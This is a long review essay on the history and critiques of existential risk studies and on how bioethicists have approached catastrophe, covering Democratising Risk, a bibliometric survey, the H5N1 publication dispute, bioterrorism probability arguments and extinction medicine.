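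Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer and philosopher, argued that extinction would be bad because of what it would do to the people alive at the time. If so, killing everyone is not enormously worse than killing nearly everyone, and there is little reason to study extinction apart from other catastrophes. She complained that her colleagues preferred "sexy" risks, which are sudden and technological, to "unsexy" ones such as soil erosion, overfishing and overpopulation.

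The scheme classifies ideas better than it classifies people. Sandberg, for example, came from the transhumanist email lists, worked for years on effective altruist grants, and has co-written papers on resilience and interacting risks. Several contributors to the 2008 book, such as its volcano and nuclear experts, wrote during the first wave without sharing its values. The scheme has no separate wave for AI safety engineers. Beard and Torres also discuss the novelists and scientists who came before the field, but they leave out Potter, whose idea of acceptable survival would have fitted the third wave fairly well.

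### "Democratising Risk"

In December 2021 Zoe Cremer, then at FHI, and Luke Kemp of CSER published *Democratising Risk*, a long attack on the first two waves, which they treated as one. They argue that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the field, and that it rests on transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism, the view that in some situations people ought to choose whatever has the best expected effect on the distant future. They grant that not every publication supports all of this approach, but say that the most widely read ones share much of it.

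Cremer and Kemp object first that hardly anyone shares these values. In one survey, only 23.6 percent of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In the World Transhumanist Association's 2007 survey of its members, 90 percent of the 760 respondents were men. Cremer and Kemp concede that an unpopular view can be true, but they are concerned about power, because scholars in the field were already advising the British government and policies to reduce the risk affect everyone.

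In *The Precipice*, Ord had tried to answer the charge of narrowness with reasons that do not depend on utilitarianism, such as obligations between generations and the virtues a civilisation should have. Cremer and Kemp reply that these are reasons to prevent extinction, and do not imply that the far future outweighs the present. They are right, but Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit argument does not depend on any of the three doctrines and still supports much more spending on prevention. The criticism therefore weakens the claim that existential risk outranks every other cause, but has little effect on the claim that governments neglect it.

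Ord defined existential risk as a threat to humanity's "longterm potential" and left open what that potential is. He proposed that people first make the world safe and then hold a "Long Reflection", an unhurried discussion of what to do with the future. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can list the threats to humanity's potential before deciding what that potential is. The plan works for extinction, which almost everyone would want to avoid. But Ord also counts a permanent return to life without farming as an existential catastrophe, and someone who cares most about equality or freedom might not agree.

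Cremer and Kemp propose separating the study of how catastrophes happen from the ethics of which futures are worth having. The separation cannot be complete, since researchers still need values to decide which disasters to study, but it would at least make clear to readers what a risk estimate refers to. Ord, for example, estimated a one in six chance of existential catastrophe within a century. Newspapers repeatedly reported this as the chance of extinction, although his figure also includes permanent dictatorship and collapse without recovery.

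The two also attack the field's methods, starting with its use of expected value. Bostrom himself had described the difficulty in a 2009 story called "Pascal's Mugging". A stranger offers the philosopher Blaise Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return for his wallet. If Pascal gives the stranger even a one in a trillion chance of telling the truth, the offer is worth:

10¹⁸ days × 10⁻¹² = 10⁶ days

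That is about 2,700 years of happiness, so he ought to hand over the wallet. The same arithmetic can justify spending any amount on a far-fetched danger if enough future lives are at stake.

Scholars in the field told Cremer and Kemp that the problem does not arise for AI, because the chance of disaster is high enough to justify action in the ordinary way. That is a good answer for anyone who puts the chance at 1 percent or more, but it does not help with remote dangers, and it depends on estimates that Cremer and Kemp distrust. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed how researchers put numbers on existential risk, and their findings partly support that distrust. They found that each method had merits, but that the field often cited poor applications of a method when better ones existed.

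Cremer and Kemp also asked why people who thought new technology so dangerous rarely proposed stopping it. Bostrom had recommended changing the order in which technologies arrive, which requires someone to know years ahead which ones will be safe. Bans have sometimes worked. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to block enemy supply routes, and research on weather weapons seems to have dwindled after a treaty banned their use in 1976. AI is harder to ban because, unlike weather weapons, it earns companies a great deal of money. Still, the criticism was good in 2021, and part of the field, including MIRI, has since accepted it.

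Cremer and Kemp's most alarming example is Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" of 2019. Bostrom imagined that anyone could make a nuclear weapon from household materials, and argued that civilisation would then survive only with extremely effective policing, perhaps including constant surveillance of everyone. Cremer and Kemp point out that a dictator could take over such a system. Bostrom had written that he regarded the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, and a reader can accept his reasoning about an imaginary technology without supporting mass surveillance. But he also presented the idea in a policy journal and a popular talk, so it was fair to judge it as possible advice to governments. Anyone judging it that way has to consider the danger of permanent tyranny, which Caplan had described in Bostrom's own 2008 book.

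Their last complaint is that the field depends on a few very rich donors. In a forum post also called *Democratising Risk*, Cremer wrote that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper, partly because of arguments about whether funders would turn against them and their institutions. In 2022 effective altruists held a contest with cash prizes for criticism of their movement, and Open Philanthropy later paid for a review of the field that Kemp co-wrote. These donors evidently tolerate some criticism, but there is no way to know how many papers researchers were too nervous to write.

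### Transhumanism, eugenics and the field's origins

Mollie Gleiberman, a researcher at the University of Antwerp, argued in a 2023 discussion paper that effective altruism had from the beginning talked to the public and new recruits about global poverty, and to committed members about a transhumanist programme. She argued that this programme came from Bostrom and Yudkowsky and was described as reducing existential risk.

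Part of this criticism is plainly true, since Bostrom's definitions stayed close to transhumanism after he replaced "posthumanity" with "technological maturity". Cremer and Kemp noted that readers can easily reject a value when an author states it, but may absorb it without noticing when it is reworded as an abstract term like "potential". It is harder to show that poverty was only a way of attracting recruits. Effective altruists have continued to give very large sums to global health, and a person who starts with malaria nets and later worries about AI may have changed their mind. People who oppose every form of human enhancement can also want to prevent pandemics.

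The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres made a more serious charge in "The TESCREAL Bundle" (*First Monday*, 2024). The acronym covers seven movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements overlap, inspired the race to build human-level AI, and descend from twentieth-century eugenics. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society. Bostrom's 2002 paper lists "dysgenic" pressures among possible disasters, meaning that less intelligent people might have more children than others, although he thought genetic engineering would arrive before this mattered.

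In 2023 James Hughes, a left-wing transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh had already called an earlier version of the argument a conspiracy theory that ignored socialists and feminists who also wanted to improve human beings. Ozy Brennan, writing from within effective altruism, objected that the seven movements disagree with one another too much to form a bundle. Bostrom rejected eugenics in its usual sense in his 2023 apology but defended wide freedom for parents to choose among embryos.

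The difference over compulsion is important because the old eugenicists had governments sterilise people by force, but the charge isn't only about compulsion. Parents who choose freely may still act on the belief that some kinds of people are worth less, and an ethic that values future minds for their greater abilities could encourage that belief. Bioethicists have debated this for decades in connection with prenatal testing.

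Gleiberman, and Gebru and Torres, make their strongest points about where the ideas came from and who promoted them. Huxley's career gives people a reason to look hard at any claim that the future will be better because it contains better minds, but it is not evidence about whether an engineered virus could kill everyone. Cremer and Kemp's objections to definitions and probabilities concern the arguments people use now, and would be just as strong if Bostrom had no ties to transhumanism.

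### The statement on pluralism

FHI and CSER held a joint workshop on these disagreements in May 2023. Eighteen attendees then signed a statement whose main author was Gideon Futerman of Oxford. The signatories included researchers from within the field, such as Sandberg, Beard, Paul Edwards of the Stanford initiative and David Thorstad of the Global Priorities Institute.

Futerman and colleagues (2023), in *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies*, argue that evidence about existential risk is too limited to show that any one approach is best, so the field should support several. They want more work from anthropology, archaeology and political science, more researchers from outside the United States and northern Europe, and less control by a few funders. They accept that this would cause more conflict and make it harder for the field to agree on priorities.

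Effective altruists who discussed the statement online were often unconvinced. One argued that it praised diversity in general but welcomed only the kinds popular on the left, since it did not invite nationalists or people hostile to gay rights, whose views are common in much of the world. Futerman agreed that a community has to draw a line somewhere, said that he would exclude racists, and explained that the statement was deliberately vague, to start a discussion. He also suggested that someone develop a conservative philosophy of existential risk based on Edmund Burke. Another commenter warned that CSER already had many kinds of dissenter, and that the loudest tended to crowd out the rest.

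The objection works against the slogan "Differences are a strength", which doesn't help a funder choose between two applications. The argument about hedging is more useful. If half of a field's forecasts depend on a sudden jump in AI abilities, the next grant should perhaps go to someone who assumes there will be no jump. The signatories could have made their case with that argument alone. In March 2024, CSER's researchers signed a further statement of principles, in which they connect catastrophic risk with social inequality and political polarisation (CSER, 2024).

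### Counting the papers

Bostrom used to complain that academics ignored the subject. Beard and Torres recall that in 2013 he compared the number of papers on various topics and found far more on dung beetles than on human extinction. The comparison supported his complaint, but only roughly, since a physicist could spend a career on nuclear winter without using the words "human extinction".

In July 2025, Jehn, Engler and colleagues published a much larger count in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*. They searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, for documents containing "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" and found 3,437. Many were false hits, because people also use "existential risk" for threats to an industry or a single patient.

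To sort the documents they used bibliographic coupling, which treats two papers as similar if they cite the same works. Each shared reference adds to the link between them, but a reference that everybody cites adds less. If 400 papers in the collection cite Bostrom's 2002 article, two papers that share it gain 1/400 of a point. If only those two cite a study of edible seaweed, they gain half a point. Software then groups the papers with the strongest links. The researchers read titles and abstracts, threw out groups on unrelated subjects, and based their review on 1,105 documents. Ten clusters remained:

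| Cluster | What its papers discuss |
|---|---|
| Foundations | Definitions, methods, and the value of future generations |
| Artificial intelligence | Loss of control, arms races and misuse; some authors think the danger exaggerated |
| Climate change | How warming could lead to global disaster, and the risks of cooling the planet artificially |
| Governance | International rules, especially for artificial cooling |
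| Pandemics | Mostly the lessons of COVID-19 |
| Transhumanism | Mostly whether moral enhancement would make people safer |
| Global resilience and food security | How to feed people if sunlight or electricity fails |
| Risk management and mitigation | How crises spread, and what past ones teach |
| Reasoning and risk | Biases in how people judge danger |
| Emerging biotechnologies, emerging futures | Engineered organisms and their possible misuse |

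The field's annual output grew from about 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. It fell in 2020, when only the pandemic cluster grew, probably because researchers dropped other work to study COVID-19. Most of the early literature was about foundations and governance, and the cluster on food began only in 2015. In a typical year, about a quarter of the papers are about AI and slightly fewer are about climate change.

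Authors in the United States and Britain wrote around 60 percent of the publications. Those in Germany, Australia and Canada also wrote a fair number, and few authors worked outside the rich countries of the OECD. About 75 percent of authors were men, according to software that guesses gender from first names. The ten most prolific authors were all men, and Baum and David Denkenberger, an engineer who studies food after catastrophes, had written the most.

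### Which criticisms the counts support

The figures support the complaint that a narrow group of people does this research. It is less certain that this narrows the field's conclusions. Beard and Torres cite a 2015 reanalysis of 40 studies in which men were more inclined than women to give utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas. This makes it plausible that the group's makeup influences the field's values, but nobody has measured that influence.

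The figures also support Cremer and Kemp's view that AI gets more attention than other dangers. If anything, they understate that attention, because much technical research on AI appears on web forums and never reaches a journal. Jehn and colleagues found surprisingly little on the collapse of ecosystems, and nuclear war did not form a cluster. But experts on nuclear war had their own journals long before 2002 and did not need the new vocabulary, so the subject may be well studied under another name.

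On the other hand, the claim that one techno-utopian approach dominates the field looks weaker than it did in 2021. Only one cluster of ten concerns transhumanism, and even there Karim Jebari argues in one paper that much longer lives could increase the risk of catastrophe. Research on climate and food does not depend on posthumans or on counting simulated minds. Cremer and Kemp supported the claim by pointing out that Bostrom's papers of 2002 and 2013 had 1,046 citations between them, while the paper by Liu and his co-authors had 24. Part of that gap is due to age, since the Liu paper was only three years old.

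Bostrom's influence remains large. His 2002 article, the 2008 book and *The Precipice* still rank highest by citations and by the catalogue's own measure of relevance, and *Superintelligence* has more citations than any of them. Most clusters link back to the foundational works, probably because authors cite them for a definition. Citations don't necessarily show agreement, though. Bostrom's critics have to cite him too, so coupling would put them in the same cluster as his followers.

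About half the documents shared too few references with the rest for the software to place them, sometimes because their reference lists were missing from the catalogue. "Democratising Risk", the best-known criticism of the field, was among these, and the reviewers had to add it by hand. The method may have missed other criticisms.

Counting papers cannot test the claims about motives. It cannot show whether someone began studying pandemics to protect a transhumanist programme, or which projects a researcher dropped for fear of losing a grant. It also cannot show whether future people matter as much as present ones.

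### Risks that interact

In 2025, Constantin Arnscheidt and eleven colleagues, including Kemp, Beard and Sandberg, published "Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk", which tries to join research on the worst outcomes, including extinction, with research on systemic risk. Systemic risk is the risk that one failure will spread through connected banks, power grids and supply chains. The paper argues that much of the danger comes from within the global system, as hazards and weaknesses produce and amplify one another.

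In 2025, another group of researchers proposed the term "global catastrophic food failure" for a worldwide food shortfall of 5 percent or more over a period of years. Jehn and colleagues note that such a shortfall would probably be more than many governments could handle by ordinary means. The definition doesn't specify a cause, so it covers a volcanic eruption, a war or several bad harvests at once.

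An eruption that cut the world's grain harvest by 4 percent would fall below that threshold. If every country shared the shortage equally, a country that imports half its grain would lose 4 percent of its supply. If exporting countries panicked and banned sales abroad, it would lose 50 percent, and most of that loss would come from the export bans rather than the eruption. Similarly, in 2008 the price of rice roughly tripled within months despite a good world harvest, largely because India, Vietnam and other exporters restricted sales.

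A researcher who looked only at eruptions would record a minor event, while one studying the food system would recommend that exporters agree in advance to keep trading. The probability of a chain of events like this is much harder to estimate than that of an eruption, because it depends on what frightened ministers decide. The approach is also less useful against a danger that might overwhelm every society, however well prepared, as Yudkowsky expects superintelligent AI to do.

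## 2010–2026: bioethicists take up human survival

While scholars of existential risk argued about their values, bioethicists were coming to the subject of catastrophe through concerns about laboratory research. In 2010 the Oxford philosophers Thomas Douglas and Julian Savulescu warned in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* that synthetic biology, the design and construction of new organisms, might eventually produce a weapon "capable of devastating humanity". They called for an "ethics of knowledge". According to *The view of synthetic biology in the field of ethics*, a later review, the spread of knowledge had been a fairly minor subject in bioethics. A dispute over bird flu soon gave bioethicists a reason to take it up.

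### The bird flu papers

Research is "dual-use" if people could use its results for good or for harm (Holtcamp 2012, *One Study, Two Paths*). For example, a study of how a flu virus becomes more contagious might help health officials recognise a dangerous strain in nature, but it might also help someone make one.

The United States set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity in 2004 to advise on such work. The board ruled on only two cases in its first decade, according to *Restricted Science* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye, 2014). In 2005 it quickly supported publishing a paper on reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. The second case, in 2011, concerned H5N1 bird flu, which had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it but did not spread easily between people. A Dutch team and an American team had made versions that spread more easily between mammals,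 and had submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

The board advised the journals to leave out details that would let others repeat the work, but it had no legal power over publication, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. The board's chairman said that people with a legitimate need should still be able to see everything. In January 2012 about 40 flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year. During the pause, the board reversed its advice, and both papers appeared in 2012.

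An ordinary research ethics committee would have had little to review, because the experiments involved no human subjects. But they put the public at risk without its consent. Bioethicists therefore had to ask whether scientists are responsible for how others use their results, and who should decide which results are too dangerous to share. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* calls the board's request unprecedented and contrasts the fear of misuse with the scientific norm of open publication, which lets other researchers check results. Partial secrecy also raised a question of fairness, because countries where bird flu was killing people had a strong claim to the details but little say in the American decision.

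The dispute came too late to prevent the most immediate danger, an accidental escape from the laboratory, because the virus already exists by the time an editor reads such a paper. In March 2012 the White House issued a policy directing federal agencies to review this kind of research when they funded it. Two years later the retired judge Ehrlich (2014) wrote in *H5N1* that there was still no consensus on how to oversee it.

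### An argument from the size of the loss

Baum and Wilson (2013), in *The Ethics of Global Catastrophic Risk from Dual-Use Bioengineering*, used the H5N1 experiments as an example in a much more general argument. Grant Wilson worked on international law at Baum's Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Human well-being, or something else about life on Earth, is valuable for its own sake, and it is better on the whole that it exists.
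2. It has the same value wherever and whenever it exists.
3. Most of the life that could ever exist lies in the future, on Earth and perhaps across the galaxy.
4. A global catastrophe could prevent that future, so reducing the risk of one should be society's top priority.
5. Bioengineering can raise the risk, for example through an engineered virus, or lower it, for example through new vaccines. People who work in the field should therefore make reducing the risk their top priority too.
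6. Dangerous research can take place in any country and harm every other, so all countries should join a treaty to regulate it.

Baum and Wilson found gaps in the existing treaties. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, allows work for protective or peaceful purposes, so it does little to prevent accidents.

They admit that some people will reject their premises. Someone who cares only about reducing suffering might even welcome extinction, since it would end all pain. They reply that hardly anyone would choose to die now to avoid a brief moment of suffering later. They also say that preventing catastrophe can remain quite important to people who give less weight to later years. It can, but such people need not put it first. With a discount of 1 percent a year, an endless future with a steady population counts for only as much as the next hundred years would without the discount,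 so preventing a catastrophe would have to compete with preventing hunger and disease.

The steps include no estimate of how likely an engineered pandemic is. If the whole future is at stake, even a tiny probability is enough, and Cremer and Kemp criticised the field for this kind of reasoning.

### An argument from probability

Bioethicists had been predicting biological terrorism for decades. Holm (2017), in *The Bioethicist Who Cried "Synthetic Biology"*, published in the *Cambridge Quarterly of Healthcare Ethics*, sets out the case they usually make:

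1. Some people want to cause mass destruction.
2. A biological weapon is one way to do it.
3. A new technology makes such a weapon easier and cheaper to produce, and easier to hide.
4. Terrorists are therefore likely to use the technology.
5. A large attack would be very bad.
6. Bioethicists should therefore take the risk very seriously.

Holm agrees that such people exist and that a large attack would be terrible, but doubts that the latest technology makes one easy, and therefore likely. Writers had imagined an amateur, alone in a garage, who could do everything from designing a germ to releasing it without falling ill or making the neighbours suspicious. The only confirmed attacks of this kind meant to kill large numbers of people were by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo in 1993. They failed so completely that the police learned of them only after the cult's nerve gas attack two years later.

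Holm thinks bioethicists keep making the prediction partly because it is useful to them. It can justify caution about a particular technology, which is reasonable if the danger is real. But writers can also use it to suggest that colleagues who study dementia or global poverty are wasting their time on small problems, or to frighten people into accepting mass surveillance or compulsory moral enhancement, which Persson and Savulescu had defended.

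Holm compares biological terrorism with familiar causes of death. If it killed 100,000 people every year, it would still kill far fewer than the 842,000 who died each year for lack of clean water. Only an attack that killed at least a tenth of humanity, Holm's definition of a global catastrophe, would obviously be a more important problem.

How likely would such an attack have to be? In 2017 the world had about 7.5 billion people, and a tenth of that is 750 million:

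750 million ÷ 842,000 ≈ 890

So an attack on that scale would cause as many deaths on average as unsafe water if it had about a one in 890 chance of happening each year. An attack that killed everyone would need only a one in 8,900 chance. Participants in the 2008 Oxford survey put the chance of extinction from an engineered pandemic at 2 percent by 2100, or roughly one in 4,600 a year. If they were right, engineered pandemics were a bigger problem than unsafe water even without counting future people. But they were guessing, and Holm's criticism applies to such guesses.

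Holm also argues that a smaller attack would probably come first, and that if it killed a million people, governments would impose such strict controls that a second attack would be much harder. This argument is less convincing for contagious diseases. The cult used anthrax, which rarely spreads from person to person, so the number of victims depends on how much the attackers can release. A small release of a contagious virus could start a pandemic, so the first successful attack might also be the worst.

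Holm's portrayal of amateurs as helpless has also become dated. Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have released some AI models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon.

The two papers are closer on policy than in their arguments. Holm accepts precautions aimed at specific dangerous activities. Baum and Wilson concede that monitoring every researcher would require very intrusive surveillance, which might itself lead to a catastrophe. But they want everyone in bioengineering to make preventing catastrophe their top priority, whereas Holm thinks bioethicists should warn about bioterrorism no more loudly than about systemic injustice.

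### Doctors and human extinction

In August 2025 the American Medical Association's *AMA Journal of Ethics* devoted an issue to human extinction, though its articles do not represent the association's policy. The issue's editor, Devin Kellis, a medical student in South Carolina, asked whether clinicians have a special obligation to help humanity survive, whether such an obligation would conflict with their existing codes of ethics, and what it would change in clinical care, public health and law.

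According to Kellis, health care ethics and the philosophy of extinction stayed apart partly because of how people once thought about extinction. When the physician Thomas Percival coined the term "medical ethics" in 1803, scientists knew of no way that humanity could die out. Many Europeans had long believed in a "Great Chain of Being", a complete order of creatures from which nothing could go missing. In *Why Should Extinction Medicine Be a Specialty?*, Kellis (2025) adds that medicine emphasises duties to one's own patients, while existential risk studies emphasises impartial utilitarianism. Kellis thinks this difference in moral theory is why no profession has adopted a duty to prevent extinction.

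Bioethicists ignored extinction in the 1980s, even while physicians were winning a Nobel Prize for warning about nuclear war. The daily demands of hospitals and research funders explain this better than old beliefs about the Great Chain, which cannot account for the contrast. The two fields do differ in moral theory, but they were never completely separate, as Savulescu's papers show.

Kellis is hostile to longtermism and, drawing on Gleiberman and other critics, accuses some longtermists and existential risk scholars of working on projects that perpetuate inequality, neocolonialism and harmful eugenics. In the editorial, Kellis cites sources for this but doesn't name any projects, so the accusation is hard to assess.

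Émile Torres makes a more precise criticism in another article in the issue Kellis edited. Some longtermists use "humanity" to include any successors people might have, even digital ones. They can therefore campaign against human extinction while accepting the disappearance of *Homo sapiens*. Doctors who joined such a campaign would need to know which meaning its organisers intended, since all their patients are *Homo sapiens*.

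### Two worlds

In *How Might Health Care Think About the Ethics of Human Extinction?*, Kellis and Torres (2025) imagine two worlds, one with 11 billion people and the other with 10 billion. A catastrophe kills exactly 10 billion people in each, leaving a billion survivors in the larger world and none in the smaller one. Parfit's comparison of two nuclear wars had varied both the number of deaths and whether humanity has a future. This case keeps the number of deaths the same, so any moral difference must come from extinction itself.

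Person-affecting theories give no weight to people who never come to exist. They lead to what Kellis and Torres call an "equivalence view", on which the two catastrophes are equally bad. On a "further-loss view", such as Bostrom's, the extinction is much worse.

The two views could give doctors different duties. If everyone freely decided not to have children, a doctor with an equivalence view would see nothing wrong with this and might be obliged to keep providing contraception, even though humanity would die out. A doctor with a further-loss view might be tempted to restrict contraception. Kellis and Torres say such a unanimous decision is extremely unlikely, but governments worried about falling birth rates could face a milder version of the same choice.

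They also suggest that many people might think longtermism logically implies that "a large fraction of the health care workforce should stop treating patients" and work on humanity's distant future instead. The moral theory implies this only if a heart surgeon could do something useful about engineered viruses and a society with fewer surgeons would be no worse at surviving.

Kellis and Torres take a position between the two views. They think a long future for humanity would be good if people's lives were worthwhile, though not worth every sacrifice, and that health professionals should do more to prevent catastrophes. But they are not convinced that the state of being extinct would be bad. These opinions are hard to combine, since if a long future is good, losing it seems to be a loss. Philosophers have tried to show that creating happy lives can be good even if it isn't bad not to create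 them, but Kellis and Torres do not explain how they would show this.

### A specialty for extinction

Kellis wants medicine to have a new specialty, "extinction medicine", which many physicians would take up in addition to their first. Kellis argues that doctors should care about extinction because it would harm every patient and nobody could cure it afterwards. Doctors also contribute to the danger, since health care produces about 4.4 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. Kellis complains that people who try to protect all of humanity need no training, while a surgeon needs nearly ten years of it.

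It is unclear how an examiner would judge the competence of a specialist in extinction. Surgeons learn from thousands of operations whose results they can see, but nobody can tell whether such a specialist has ever prevented an extinction.

Kellis argues for a wider idea of health by imagining that everyone could live for more than a century in perfect well-being, but that humanity would then die out in 200 years, much earlier than it had to. Kellis says these people would not be healthy, because health includes the survival of the species. Most doctors would probably say that the people were healthy and that their species was in danger, which describes the case just as fully without redefining health.

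Kellis calls everyone who has been, is or could be a patient the "League of Patients". Two other contributors to the issue, the political theorist Elizabeth Finneron-Burns and the psychiatrist Susan McNair, doubt that this idea would help, because even people alive today disagree about how to share doctors and money, and nobody knows what patients will need in five hundred years. They also think the idea adds nothing to the ordinary duty to care about future generations, which already covers health.

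In the more practical article on nuclear war, Ghee Rye Lee, Kellis and two colleagues show that the four familiar principles of bioethics give doctors grounds to oppose nuclear weapons. Preventing a war would protect patients from harm, justice requires asking whether the money spent on the weapons would do more good in health care, and informing voters respects their autonomy. They suggest that doctors support a promise by the American government never to use nuclear weapons first. They also advise doctors to begin with burns, radiation and famine when they discuss nuclear war, since scientists disagree about whether it could cause extinction. The four principles apply here because the victims would be people alive now, and the argument would apply equally well to a war that most of humanity survived.

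### Bioethics for the planet

In the same month, 22 scholars made a broader proposal in *The Lancet*. In *Bioethics for the planet*, Anderson, Troy and colleagues (2025) argue that conventional bioethics is poorly equipped to guide health workers and officials on climate change and other damage to the systems that support life. They want the "bios" in "bioethics" to cover the whole biosphere, and the field to be less centred on human beings. The first author, the historian of medicine Warwick Anderson, had already warned in *Toward Planetary Health Ethics?* (2023) that routine responses to crises such as COVID-19 can make bioethicists "prisoners of the proximate".

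The lawyer Wesley J. Smith, a conservative critic of bioethics at the Discovery Institute, ridiculed the *Lancet* article in *Only Bioethics Can Save the Planet! Really?* (Mind Matters, 2025). He wrote that mainstream bioethics is mostly left-wing politics "presuming to be universalist moral expertise". He also scorned the proposal to bring in Indigenous thinkers, refugees, disabled people and the young, because it seemed to let anyone be a bioethicist.

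The two complaints conflict, because if bioethicists lack the knowledge to advise on the planet, they have a good reason to bring in people who have it. But the worry about expertise is fair. A bioethicist can help a health ministry think about who should bear the cost of cutting emissions, but training in medical ethics does not equip anyone to judge how much warming a given cut would prevent or which party's energy policy is best.

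Other critics thought the proposal did not go far enough. In *Bioethics for a burning planet*, Wabnitz, Pratt and colleagues (2025) object to building bioethics on Western concepts of health and ask bioethicists to consider how they may have helped maintain the status quo. Verina Wild, one of these critics, also co-wrote the *Lancet* article.

These authors call for a less human-centred ethics, whereas most scholars of existential risk usually appeal to human values when they argue against catastrophe, as *Ecocentrism and Biosphere Life Extension* observes. Baum and Wilson had tried to reconcile the two approaches by pointing out that only humans could carry life to other planets before the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable. This gives people who value ecosystems a reason to protect civilisation, but only if they also care about ecosystems elsewhere in the galaxy.

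### Common ground and remaining differences

Lo Sapio (2023), in *Bioethics and the Ethics of Extinction*, argues that bioethics as Potter and Hans Jonas understood it was the first systematic "ethics of extinction", and that recent philosophers have unexpectedly returned to it. Jonas told people not to endanger the conditions for humanity's indefinite survival, and Lo Sapio sees an echo of this in Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential disaster. The resemblance is partial, because Jonas wanted to preserve "genuine human life", whereas Bostrom counted a permanent failure to go beyond it as a disaster.

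Lo Sapio also doubts that most people can live by longtermism. Following Persson and Savulescu, he argues that human moral feelings developed in small groups, so people care most about those near them and about harm that will come soon. This makes it hard for them to care about people who do not exist yet and can never return a favour. That difficulty does not show that people have no duty to future generations, and institutions can sometimes act even when individuals feel little concern, as when a government pays for flood defences that will outlast its current voters.

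As of 2026, writers in both fields discuss engineered viruses, nuclear war, climate change and AI, and can support many of the same measures, such as better disease surveillance. Existential risk scholars who study fragile food systems or the social causes of disaster are often closer to the *Lancet* authors than to Bostrom. But agreement about a danger has not always led bioethicists to act. A recent post in Bioethics Today's *Climate Change* describes a common reply to proposals for greener health care, which is that the problem is serious but the remedy is impractical.

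The main remaining disagreement is over how much weight to give to future people and how much to present injustice. Climate change is a clear example. Kellis cites a World Health Organization estimate that warming will cause about 250,000 extra deaths a year between 2030 and 2050, more than 90 percent of them in low- and middle-income countries. That is about five million deaths in twenty years. For many bioethicists, the unfairness of those deaths is itself a reason to act. In early 2026, Arguedas Ramírez, Bruce and colleagues (2026) subtitled their *Global Bioethics Bulletin* "dispatches on climate justice". Ord, by contrast, put the chance that climate change will cause an existential catastrophe within a century at about one in a thousand, far below his estimates for engineered pandemics and AI. A longtermist who accepted those figures would give most of the next grant to work on engineered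 pandemics and AI, even if climate change were certain to kill more people in the next twenty years.
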